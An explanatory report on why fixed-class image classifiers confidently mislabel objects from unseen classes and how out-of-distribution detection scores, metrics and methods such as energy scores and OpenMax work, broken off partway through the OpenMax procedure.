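# How classifiers with a fixed set of classes mislabel new object types, and how embeddings are used to detect novelty in single inputs and in batches

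## Classifiers, embeddings and the kinds of new input

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. To build one for images, engineers label photographs by category and train a neural network to predict the labels. An ordinary classifier is closed-set, meaning that it must give every input one of the labels from its training, whatever the input shows. The categories it was trained on are its known classes. All other categories are unseen classes, and an input from an unseen class is a novel input.

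*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) traces formal definitions of "discordant observations", meaning observations that do not belong with the rest, to the nineteenth century. The branch that deals with deep classifiers is much newer. It is usually called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a name that first appeared in 2017 according to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021). An OOD input comes from a different distribution than the training data, and inputs of unseen classes are one of several kinds.

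A small experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates most of the problem. The researchers trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on the cats, trucks and airplanes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes. They then gave the network pictures of dogs, which it could only label as cats, trucks or airplanes, and asked whether anything inside it distinguished the dogs from the classes it was trained on.

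### From photograph to label

A classifier of this sort has two parts. The encoder, which is nearly the whole network, turns the photograph $x$ into an embedding $e(x)$, a vector of numbers (512 of them in a standard ResNet-18). Pixels are a poor basis for comparing photographs. Ruff and colleagues point out that, pixel by pixel, a cat can be closer to a dog of similar colour and fur than to cats of other breeds. Training pushes the encoder to place photographs of the same class close together and away from those of other classes.

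The remaining part is a linear layer. It holds one weight vector $w_k$ and one constant $b_k$ for each known class $k$, and from them it computes a raw score, the logit:

$$f_k(x) = w_k \cdot e(x) + b_k$$

The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp(f_k(x))}{\sum_j \exp(f_j(x))}$$

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a photograph of a dog the logits 4 for cat, 1 for truck and 0 for airplane. Softmax exponentiates these to get about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, then divides each by their sum, 58.3, to get probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The classifier outputs "cat", the class with the highest probability. Softmax divides all the probability among the known classes and leaves none for "something else". The consequences depend on how the network learned its three classes.

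### What can be new about a photograph

The dog belongs to an unseen class, and researchers call the arrival of such classes semantic shift. Unseen classes differ in how closely they resemble the known ones. For CIFAR-10, *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) lists the classes of a sister dataset, CIFAR-100, as near novelty, and handwritten digits, house numbers and pictures of textures as far novelty. Some near classes are very similar to known ones. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, note that CIFAR-10 has automobiles and trucks while CIFAR-100 has a separate class of pickup trucks. According to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), near and far are the ends of a spectrum, and studies define them differently, though "near" usually means that detection is hard.

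Covariate shift is a change in conditions that leaves the class the same, as with a cat in fog. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) lists weather, lighting and sensor characteristics as typical causes. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) distinguish covariate shift from the appearance of a new class using $P(X)$, the distribution of inputs, and $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of each label given the input. Under covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y \mid X)$ does not. For example, a dog in a raincoat against a dark background looks unlike the training dogs, but "dog" is still the right answer. When a classifier for dogs and cats is shown a fox, $P(Y \mid X)$ itself has changed.

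Authors disagree about what an unseen class does to $P(X)$. The primer in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect* treats $P(X)$ as roughly constant, Tamang and colleagues allow that it may or may not change, and Yang and colleagues hold that a shift in the labels also shifts the inputs. Yang and colleagues are surely right about the running example, since the training set contained no dogs. The shift may still be small in the encoder's embeddings, which are all that an embedding-based detector receives.

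A more practical disagreement is over whether a detector should flag the cat in fog at all. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results on a "full-spectrum" benchmark, where inputs under changed conditions count as known and the classifier ought to label them correctly. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes altered versions of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, among the inputs to detect. Two papers can therefore both report "OOD detection" but count opposite behaviour on the same foggy cat as correct. Yang and colleagues sensibly propose that a detector should flag inputs to which the classifier cannot, or should not, extend what it learned. In medical imaging, these may include a scan from an unfamiliar machine. In everyday recognition, they don't include the cat in fog, so flagging it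 is a mistake.

A hairless cat is a rare member of a known class. The training distribution already included such cats with low probability, so seeing one doesn't mean the distribution has shifted, though the training set may have contained only two of them or none. Any method that measures how unusual an input looks is likely to rate the hairless cat as at least as unusual as a dog.

A photograph of a cat on a truck poses a different problem. Both objects belong to known classes, and the classifier's uncertainty between "cat" and "truck" is reasonable. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (Becktor, Schöller and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty between classes, called aleatoric, from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, called epistemic. The cat on the truck produces a lot of aleatoric uncertainty. This case suits an old technique called the reject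 option, in which the classifier gives no label when none is convincing. *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection* (Masana, Ruiz and colleagues, 2018) points out that the reject option assumes the input belongs to a known class, which is false for a dog.

### Four research fields and their overlapping names

Open-set recognition requires a classifier to label the cats, trucks and airplanes correctly and to reject the dogs. In a typical benchmark, according to Yang and colleagues, researchers train a classifier on six of the ten digit classes in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and test it on all ten.

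OOD detection has the same goal when the task is classification, but researchers usually treat one whole dataset as known and draw the unfamiliar inputs from other datasets. For instance, they may use CIFAR-10 photographs as the known data and images of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. They may also train on extra examples of outliers, which is discouraged in open-set recognition because its theoretical guarantees apply to a classifier trained without them. OOD detection also covers tasks other than classification.

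Novelty detection does not require labels and only determines whether an input belongs to any known class. Anomaly detection defines what is normal, treats everything normal as one group and looks for any deviation. A scratch on a factory part is an anomaly even though the type of part hasn't changed. Yang and colleagues add outlier detection, which finds the unusual items in a complete collection and has no separate training stage. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) repeats this five-way division, so the division is still in use.

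Other papers define these terms differently. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) defines novelty detection as the extreme case of open-set recognition with a single known class, and anomaly detection as the setting where the training data may already contain some anomalies. Masana and colleagues use "novelty" for unseen classes related to the known ones and "anomaly" for unrelated material. They trained a small network on the digits 2, 6 and 7 and found that the digits 1, 5 and 9 landed too close to the known clusters, even with a training method designed to keep classes well apart. Unrelated photographs and random noise landed further away.

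Ruff and colleagues report yet another usage. If cats are the normal class, a dog is an anomaly, a LaPerm (a rare breed) is an outlier, and a new breed of cat is a novelty. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) makes the same distinctions with horses and a zebra, and adds that some studies use all the words interchangeably. Ruff and colleagues set the distinction aside because the detection methods are essentially the same whichever word is used. Some authors would therefore call the dog in the running example an anomaly and others a novelty, so a paper's test inputs are a better guide to its subject than its title.

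### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Nearly every detector computes a novelty score for each input, which is higher when the input looks less like the known classes, and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. (Many papers reverse the sign, so that a high score means "known".) Flagging a known input is a false alarm, and accepting a novel one is a miss. The false alarm rate is the share of known inputs that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of novel inputs that it accepts.

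The table gives invented scores for 20 photographs of cats, trucks and airplanes and 5 photographs of dogs. The last two columns show the error rates when the threshold is set to that row's score.

| Novelty score | Known photographs | Dogs | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 6 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 20% | 40% |
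| 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 5% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 1 (the hairless cat) | 0 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 2 | 0% | 100% |

With the threshold at 0.3, the detector flags the four known photographs above it (4 of 20, or 20%) and accepts the one dog below it (1 of 5, also 20%). Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the scores without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots the share of dogs detected against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a random novel input scores higher than a random known one. The table's 20 known photographs and 5 dogs form 100 pairs. The dog at 0.2 outscores 10 known photographs, the dog at 0.4 outscores 16, the dog at 0.6 outscores 19, and the two dogs at 0.8 each outscore all 20. The dog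 scores higher in 85 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. A perfect detector scores 1 and random scoring gives 0.5. When Li and colleagues scored their real dogs with a standard measure of distance between embeddings, the AUROC was 0.537.

FPR95 is the miss rate at the lowest threshold that accepts at least 95% of known inputs. Nineteen of the 20 known photographs score 0.5 or less. At that threshold the detector accepts two of the five dogs, so FPR95 is 40%.

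The usefulness of an alarm depends on how common dogs are, but none of these figures does. Among 1,000 photographs of which 10 show dogs, a detector with the rates at 0.5 would flag 6 dogs and about 50 known photographs, so only about one alarm in nine would be right. Hendrycks and colleagues also report AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, because it accounts for this base rate.

### What "false positive" means

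FPR95 stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", and readers with a background in statistics will probably misread it. In statistics, a positive is usually a detection, so a false positive is a false alarm. Ruff and colleagues follow this convention, calling a flag on a normal input a type I error and a missed anomaly a type II error. Much of the OOD literature does the reverse. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, count known inputs as positives, so a false positive is a new input accepted as known, such as a dog that passes for a cat. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* use the same convention as Liang, Li and Srikant.

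Not everyone in the field follows this custom. Hendrycks and colleagues count OOD inputs as the positives, so their FPR95 is the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. To catch at least 95% of the five dogs in the table, a detector must catch all five, which requires lowering the threshold to 0.1, where half the known photographs set off an alarm. The same detector on the same photographs therefore has an FPR95 of 40% by Liang and colleagues' definition and 50% by Hendrycks and colleagues'. Becktor and colleagues found papers that cite one another but switch between the definitions without explanation. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) links the acceptance of OOD inputs to a model's "propensity for false alarms", a phrase most people would use for the opposite error, flagging a known input as OOD.

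To avoid the ambiguity, the rest of this report uses "false alarm" only for known inputs and "miss" only for novel ones, as defined above. FPR95 is always a miss rate.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a starting assumption, called the null hypothesis, is true. The smaller the p-value, the worse the assumption fits. If the null hypothesis is that a photograph belongs to a known class, a novelty score of 0.6 has a p-value of roughly 0.05, because only one of the table's 20 photographs of known classes scored that high. Conformal p-values make this kind of count rigorous.

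## Why an unseen class receives a known label

When a classifier trained only on cats, trucks and airplanes labels a dog "cat", up to three problems contribute to the error. Its final layer must assign every input to one of those three classes. Its confidence can rise as an embedding moves away from the training data. And training did not require its encoder to represent the features that distinguish dogs from cats. Fixing one of these problems can leave the other two unsolved.

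### The forced choice

Zhou, Ye and Zhan (2021), in *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition*, write the output of a classifier with $K$ known classes as

$$\hat{y} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{k=1,\dots,K} \; w_k \cdot e(x)$$

which means "the class with the largest logit" (they omit the constants $b_k$). Any list of $K$ numbers has a largest entry, so the formula always returns a label. Zhou and colleagues put all novel inputs into an extra class, $K+1$, but the formula searches only from 1 to $K$. Every dog is therefore an error, however good the encoder is. If one photograph in ten shows a dog, accuracy cannot exceed 90%.

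For example, suppose the embedding has two numbers instead of 512, the constants are zero, and the weight vectors are (2, 0) for cat, (0, 2) for truck and (−1, −1) for airplane. A dog with the embedding (2, 0.5) gets logits of 4 for cat, 1 for truck and −2.5 for airplane, which softmax converts to a 95.1% probability for cat.

The classifier outputs "cat" wherever the cat logit is higher than the other two. This region is a wedge with its point at the origin. One edge runs from the origin through (1, 1), where cat and truck tie, and the other through (1, −3), where cat and airplane tie. The truck and airplane wedges cover the rest of the plane. All three wedges extend infinitely, and no region is left for "none of these". Even at the origin, where each class has a probability of exactly one third, the software breaks the tie and outputs a label.

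The wedges still fill the space when there are more classes and more dimensions. *SpHOR* (Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge, 2025) says that closed-set classification assumes the known classes occupy the entire feature space. It gives the example of a classifier for five types of skin cancer, which may assign a sixth type to one of the five.

The forced choice explains why the dog gets a known label, but not why the label comes with 95.1% confidence. A classifier could in principle assign the dog a probability of about one third for each class, and a user could then ignore the label.

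### Confidence far from the training data

When the $b_k$ are zero, multiplying an embedding by a constant multiplies its logits by the same constant. A constant greater than 1 therefore widens the gaps between the logits, and softmax depends exponentially on those gaps.

| Dog's embedding | Cat logit | Truck logit | Airplane logit | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.25) | 2 | 0.5 | −1.25 | 79.2% |
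| (2, 0.5) | 4 | 1 | −2.5 | 95.1% |
| (4, 1) | 8 | 2 | −5 | 99.8% |

When the original embedding is multiplied by ten, the other two classes together get about one part in ten trillion of the probability. All these embeddings point in the same direction, so the dog is no more catlike than before.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved a similar result for whole networks, scaling the input rather than the embedding. The theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

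The proof follows an input $x$ outward as a factor $\alpha$ multiplies it. The regions are convex, so the path cannot leave one and later re-enter it. Because there are finitely many regions, the path must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on each logit changes at a constant rate, and the class whose logit rises fastest pulls away from the others without limit. Therefore, for some class $k$,

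$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{\exp(f_k(\alpha x))}{\sum_j \exp(f_j(\alpha x))} = 1$$

The result holds for almost every $x$, provided no two classes have identical linear parts in the final region. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine an ordinary trained network breaking this condition. Dividing all the logits by a fixed number does not help, because the gaps between them still grow without bound.

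Pixel values, however, have a minimum and a maximum, so photographs can't be scaled without limit and the theorem does not apply to them directly. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by scaling images of random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence on each one. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median scaling factor was 8.1. When they forced the pixel values back into the valid range, 99.9% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence. The problem therefore also occurs in valid images, though a camera would rarely produce images like these.

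On more ordinary inputs, confidence can rise or fall as inputs become less like the training data, depending on the network and the data. The CIFAR-10 network's top probability averaged 0.949 on its own test photographs, 0.764 on CIFAR-100, 0.800 on house numbers and 0.825 on smoothed noise, so it was more confident about noise than about photographs of unseen classes. A network for handwritten digits was less confident about noise, where its top probability averaged 0.463, than about grey photographs (0.492) or letters (0.821).

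Whether confidence grows far from the training data depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, an older design in which each logit is a sum of bump-shaped functions centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, these functions fade to zero, so every class gets a probability close to $1/K$.

They also trained ReLU networks to spread their probabilities evenly over noise, including noise that an algorithm had adjusted to raise confidence. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on noise fell from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest possible value with ten classes, and its confidence on house numbers fell from 0.800 to 0.263. But its confidence stayed at 0.764 on CIFAR-100, whose classes were not in its training data but resemble those that were.

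### Open space risk

The cat wedge is infinite, but the training cats fill only a small part of it. Walter Scheirer and co-authors turned this mismatch into a number, open space risk, in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). Let $f(x) = 1$ wherever a recogniser accepts an input as a cat, and 0 elsewhere. Open space, $O$, is the region far from every training cat, and $S$ is a large ball that contains both the training cats and $O$. The risk is

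$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_S f(x)\,dx}$$

or the share of the accepted region that lies far from any known cat. Scheirer and co-authors proposed to train recognisers by minimising this risk together with the usual error on the training data.

Suppose the cats' embeddings fill a disc of radius 1 around (2, 0), and everything outside the disc counts as open space. Within 10 units of the origin, the cat wedge has an area of about 102 and the disc an area of 3.14, so the open space risk is 97%. Within 100 units, it is 99.97%. The calculation doesn't use accuracy on cats, trucks and airplanes, so a classifier with perfect accuracy can have an open space risk close to 100%.

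Setting a minimum probability doesn't solve this. Requiring 95% for "cat" trims the edges of the wedge, but confidence grows along every ray inside it, so the accepted region is still infinite. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reports that such a threshold improves recognition somewhat, but concludes that deep networks still don't meet the formal definition of open-set recognition. In the first of two training stages, Bahavan and colleagues make the region finite by rescaling the vectors that represent the images to a fixed length, which confines them to the surface of a sphere.

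One objection to open space risk is that its value depends on choices with no obvious right answer, which in the example are the size of the ball and the cutoff for "far". A more serious objection is that the formula measures volume, and novel objects aren't spread evenly over that volume. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proved that no detection method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which new inputs matter. Open space risk assumes that novelty lies far from the known examples. This assumption suits a classifier faced with extreme inputs, but it doesn't help with a dog whose embedding lands inside the disc of cats, because that dog isn't in open space.

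### Features that training never rewarded

Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, normally the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. The loss depends on the embedding only through the probabilities, and these depend only on differences between logits:

$$\log \frac{p_i(x)}{p_j(x)} = (w_i - w_j) \cdot e(x) + b_i - b_j$$

With three classes, there are only two independent differences between class scores, so at any point in training only two of the embedding's 512 directions affect the probabilities. The gradient passed back to the encoder also lies within those two directions.

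If fur is enough to separate cats from trucks and airplanes, encoding the shape of the muzzle as well barely reduces the training loss. Once the classifier assigns the correct label to a cat image with probability 0.99, the loss on that image is about 0.01, and a more detailed representation of cats could hardly lower it. The encoder may still preserve some differences between cats and dogs by accident, but the loss does not reward it for doing so.

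Li and colleagues give this explanation for their experiment with the dogs. Their network had an accuracy of 0.95 on the three known classes, but its embeddings of dogs overlapped those of cats almost entirely when plotted along the two directions of greatest variation. They obtained the AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding lies from the nearest class average, adjusted for how widely the embeddings normally spread.

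The experiment is small, and it doesn't prove that the embeddings contained no information that distinguishes the dogs. A two-dimensional plot can miss a separation in the other 510 directions, and a distance that weights every direction by its spread can obscure a difference in one useful direction. But the result is what the argument about the loss predicts, and a user who had only the 0.95 accuracy would have no reason to expect it.

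If unseen classes receive known labels because the network lacks the features to tell them apart, then training it to distinguish more classes should improve novelty detection. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) tested this on CIFAR-100 in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*. They chose ten classes at random as known and ten as novel, then trained one network on the known classes alone and another on the known classes plus the remaining 80. They scored each image using only the logits for the ten known classes, treating a low maximum as a sign of novelty. Training on the extra classes raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

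This large gain has more than one possible cause. The second network was trained on nine times as many photographs. CIFAR-100 also groups its classes into sets of five related ones, so the extra 80 classes probably included some closely related to most of the novel classes.

In *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) avoid both difficulties by training separate networks on the same bird photographs, labelled by species, genus, family or order. The networks trained on species labels were best at detecting unfamiliar birds, even when those birds belonged to a different family or order and a coarser label would have been enough. Lang and colleagues attribute this to an established link between accuracy on known classes and detection of new ones, and richer features would explain why the two improve together.

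### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer try to explain why a low maximum logit is a sign of novelty, when elaborate methods for finding outliers among embeddings often do no better. Their familiarity hypothesis is that the maximum logit falls mainly because familiar features are absent, not because the network has detected anything new. A logit is a weighted sum of features. If a dog triggers the network's detector for fur but not its detectors for a cat's eyes and ears, the "cat" logit is lower than it usually is for a cat.

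Several research groups have found that novel objects produce shorter embeddings than known ones. In a network that Dietterich and Guyer trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, a known object activated about ten features above a level of 1, while an object from the other four classes activated about six. Their plot of the embeddings shows the known classes in six clusters away from the centre, with the novel objects mostly in between.

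This limits the danger of growing confidence. The theorem of Hein and colleagues concerns inputs that move away from the origin, but photographs of unseen objects tend to have embeddings closer to it. In the worked example, halving the dog's embedding leaves the label as "cat" but lowers its probability from 95.1% to 79.2%, and that drop gives the detector a signal. The tendency toward smaller embeddings also weakens the case for open space risk as a practical measure, because the distant regions that make up most of open space contain few real photographs.

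To find out which features cause the drop, Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, birds and trains, and tested it on seven others, including cats, buses and sofas. They blurred the object in each photograph of a known class and recorded which features changed, to separate features that respond to the object from those that respond to the background. They then divided the features further by whether blurring raised or lowered them and whether they counted for or against the class.

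For each of 857 photographs of novel objects, they calculated how much each group of features had reduced the maximum logit. In the photograph with the highest novelty score, features that normally signal the object and count in favour of the class accounted for a drop of 6.23. Features that count against the class and become stronger when the object is missing accounted for another 1.11. Features that respond to an object and count against the class accounted for only 0.13, although this is the group where one would expect positive evidence that the object was something else. Across all 857 photographs, the first group explained nearly all the variation in the score.

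Some of this result follows from arithmetic, because a maximum logit is a sum of mostly positive terms, and a low one usually means that those terms have shrunk. The classifier was also a poor detector, with an AUROC of 0.671. The blurring left the objects' outlines intact, so features that respond to outlines may not have been counted. The near absence of evidence against the class is more informative, because the arithmetic does not guarantee it.

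The hypothesis also predicts specific failures. Hiding part of a known object removes familiar features, so it should cause false alarms. When Dietterich and Guyer compared blurred known objects with unblurred novel ones, the AUROC fell from 0.671 to 0.540. They also make two predictions that they did not test. They expect a photograph of a familiar object next to a novel one to pass as known, because the familiar object supplies all the expected features, and they expect that an attacker could easily hide a novel object by raising one logit.

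They also predicted that the maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis distance, which is not limited to the features relevant to each class. It did on all five benchmarks they tried, scoring 0.883 against 0.597 on CIFAR-10, for example. This is weaker support than it looks, because the Mahalanobis distance could perform badly for other reasons.

Lang and colleagues trained several networks on the same birds or insects and measured how much the networks disagreed about each input. Disagreement was better than the maximum logit at detecting the most distant classes, plants and fungi, but the maximum logit was better at detecting close relatives of the known species. So familiarity is not the only usable signal, at least when the new object is very different from the known ones.

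Dietterich and Guyer suspect that the limitation is inherent in learning from data that does not contain the novel classes. They compare it to a 1970 experiment in which Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper raised kittens among only vertical or only horizontal lines. The kittens later ignored a rod held in the direction they had never seen. The comparison is loose, but it illustrates how a visual system may fail to register an unfamiliar pattern at all.

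### Is it the nearest class?

A classifier can assign a novel object to a known class that is not the nearest one, under either of the two most natural meanings of "nearest." The common summary that a novel object goes to the nearest known class is therefore true or false depending on what "nearest" means.

One meaning of "nearest" is the smallest distance between embeddings, and a classifier does not always choose the class that is nearest in this sense. Suppose that in the worked example the average cat, truck and airplane have embeddings equal to their weight vectors, and that a new object has the embedding (0.2, 0.1). It lies 1.63 units from the average airplane, 1.80 from the average cat and 1.91 from the average truck. Its logits are 0.4 for cat, 0.2 for truck and −0.3 for airplane, so the classifier labels it "cat" although it is nearest to the average airplane. This happens because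 the linear layer compares weighted sums, which depend on the vectors' directions and lengths together. The class with the highest logit is usually also the nearest when clusters are well separated. The two are most likely to differ near the centre of the embedding space, where Dietterich and Guyer found most of the novel objects.

Similarity in meaning is an even less reliable guide, although it fits the dogs labelled as cats and most of the results of Lang and colleagues, who measured how closely classes were related by counting the steps up the biological tree to a common ancestor. New birds from the same genus as a known species were the hardest to detect, with an AUROC of 0.68 for a single network, and detection generally became easier as the relationship grew more distant. Lang and colleagues use the term "familiarity trap" for cases where a network confuses a new class with a similar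 known one with high confidence.

But plants and fungi broke the pattern. Both the bird networks and the insect networks found them harder to detect than distantly related animals. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants often appear in the background of bird and insect photographs, so the networks had learned to treat leaves and stems as familiar. (The study measured whether the networks could tell that an object was new, and not which label they gave it, so it bears on the question only indirectly.)

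Li and colleagues also found that networks trained on ImageNet labeled pictures of striped textures with as much confidence as photographs of their own classes, although no everyday object is an obvious closest match for a pattern of stripes. They give the hypothetical example of a cat-and-dog classifier that confidently mislabels an airplane because the airplane happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs.

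The classifier assigns a new object to the class whose learned features the object triggers most strongly, after weighting. This is often the class the object most resembles, because similar things tend to trigger similar features. Resemblance becomes an unreliable guide to the label when the known classes differ in some superficial way that unrelated objects can share.

### When someone adds up the labels

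A wrong label does more damage when people use a classifier to count things. *A Representation Analysis of Image Anomaly Detection* (Dietterich, 2021) describes BugID, a project that assesses the health of streams from the small animals living in them. Workers net and photograph specimens, and a classifier sorts them into 54 classes with about 90% accuracy. A specimen from outside the 54 classes would add to the count of one of them, and accuracy on the known classes would not reveal the error.

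In the 1999 KDD Cup, contestants trained classifiers on records of simulated network connections, then sorted 311,029 test records into normal traffic and four families of attack. The organisers had included types of attack in the test that did not occur in the training data. According to Charles Elkan's published results, the winning entry labelled 80,767 records as normal, when the test set contained 60,593 normal records.

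Most of the excess came from attacks in which an outsider gains access to a machine over the network. The winner labelled 14,527 of the 16,189 records of these attacks normal. Two types absent from the training data, snmpgetattack and snmpguess, made up 10,147 of the records. The other types made up only 6,042, so even if the winner labelled all of those normal, it must also have labelled at least 8,485 records of the two unseen types normal.

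The winning classifier may also have missed up to 6,042 attacks of types that were not new, and the training data contained few examples of the family, so unseen types were only part of the problem. The correct family was one of the available labels and the classifier still chose "normal", so the forced choice did not cause the errors. What the classifier had learned about known attacks did not extend to the new ones, and the totals made the network look safer than it was.

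## Low confidence as a sign of novelty

The novelty detectors that need the least computation use numbers the classifier already produces. A classifier trained to recognize cats normally gives a photograph of a cat one large logit and a top probability near 1, so a photograph that gets neither may show something the classifier wasn't trained on. Most of these detectors need no retraining and no extra data beyond a calibration set for the threshold. Researchers disagree about what low confidence means, since a classifier can be unsure because the object is new or because the photograph shows two classes it knows, such as a cat sitting on a truck.

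### Four scores

Written so that a higher value means "more novel", the four common scores are:

- top probability (often called maximum softmax probability): $1 - \max_k p_k(x)$
- entropy: $-\sum_k p_k(x) \log p_k(x)$
- maximum logit: $-\max_k f_k(x)$
- energy: $E(x) = -\log \sum_k \exp(f_k(x))$

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed maximum softmax probability as a simple baseline in 2016, and researchers still compare new methods with it. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the energy score. The logarithm in its formula is a smoothed version of the maximum logit. It is slightly larger than the maximum when the other logits are much smaller, and exceeds it by more when others are close to it. Many papers drop the minus sign and report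 "negative energy", which is high for known inputs.

The table applies the scores to the two-dimensional classifier from the previous section, whose weight vectors are (2, 0) for cat, (0, 2) for truck and (−1, −1) for airplane. It shows the top probability and maximum logit themselves, so low values in those two columns suggest novelty.

| Photograph | Embedding | Logits (cat, truck, airplane) | Top probability | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy |
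|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cat | (2, 0) | 4, 0, −2 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 4 | −4.02 |
| Cat on a truck | (1.5, 1.5) | 3, 3, −3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 3 | −3.69 |
| Dog | (2, 0.5) | 4, 1, −2.5 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 4 | −4.05 |
| Dog, embedding half as long | (1, 0.25) | 2, 0.5, −1.25 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 2 | −2.23 |

The cat on the truck scores as more novel than the first dog on all four measures, so any threshold that flags that dog also flags the cat, even though cats and trucks are both known classes. The dog's energy score even makes it look slightly more familiar than the average cat.

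The second dog is the most novel of the four by maximum logit and energy, but the cat on the truck is still the most novel by top probability and entropy. Top probability and entropy are computed from softmax, which uses only the differences between logits and so loses much of the information about the embedding's length. Dietterich and Guyer found that real photographs of unseen objects tend to have short embeddings, which is a good reason to prefer maximum logit and energy, since they keep this information.

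Liu and colleagues make the same point with an identity:

$$\log \max_k p_k(x) = \max_k f_k(x) + E(x)$$

For the first dog, the maximum logit plus the energy is 4 − 4.05 = −0.05, the logarithm of the top probability, 0.95. Known inputs tend to have a high maximum logit and a low energy, so adding the two cancels part of the signal. In one of the paper's examples, a CIFAR-10 network gave a top probability of 1.0 to a photograph of a known class and 0.99 to a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Over six sets of unfamiliar images, switching from top probability to energy cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on textures and house numbers.

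They also argue that energy follows the probability density of the inputs, so a high energy means a photograph is unlikely under the training distribution. Training does not guarantee this, because the loss depends only on differences between logits. A network could add the same amount to all three of a photograph's logits without changing its loss, and the energy would drop by that amount. When energy works, it is because of how networks happen to behave after training.

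Which score works better depends on the network. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) compared scores on several ImageNet classifiers, averaging over five sets of unfamiliar images. With Swin-B, FPR95 (lower is better) was 61% for top probability and 78% for energy. With ConvNeXt-B, it was 78% for top probability and 50% for energy. Without examples of the novel objects to come, a user can't directly test which score will work better.

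ODIN, introduced by Liang, Li and Srikant, modifies the top probability. It divides the logits by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax. It also alters each image slightly in the direction that raises its top probability, because this tends to raise it more for known inputs than for new ones. In *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) trained one network on half the classes of ImageNet and another on half the classes of Places, a collection of scenes. They then tested each network on the classes they had left out. ODIN raised the AUROC from 0.785 to 0.852 on ImageNet, but lowered it from 0.589 to 0.474 on Places, which is worse than chance.

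### OpenMax

OpenMax, introduced in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, adds a "none of these" option to the classifier. It uses the whole pattern of logits. An image of a great white shark should produce a high logit for its own class, fairly high logits for other sharks and for whales, and low ones for birds and baseballs. An image with a high logit for "great white shark" but without the rest of this pattern is suspect.

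1. For each known class $j$, average the logit vectors of the training photographs that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure how far each of those photographs lies from its class average, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances (the paper uses 20 per class). Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, recommends this family of curves for the purpose. The fitted curve gives the probability that a photograph at distance $d$ is an outlier:

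$$F_j(d) = 1 - \exp\left(-\left(\frac{d - \tau_j}{\lambda_j}\right)^{\kappa_j}\right)$$

3. For a new photograph, rank the classes by logit and measure the distance $d_j$ to the average of each of the top $\alpha$ classes (10 in the ImageNet experiments).
4. Multiply the logit of the class in position $i$ by a weight, which is smaller when the photograph is further from that class:

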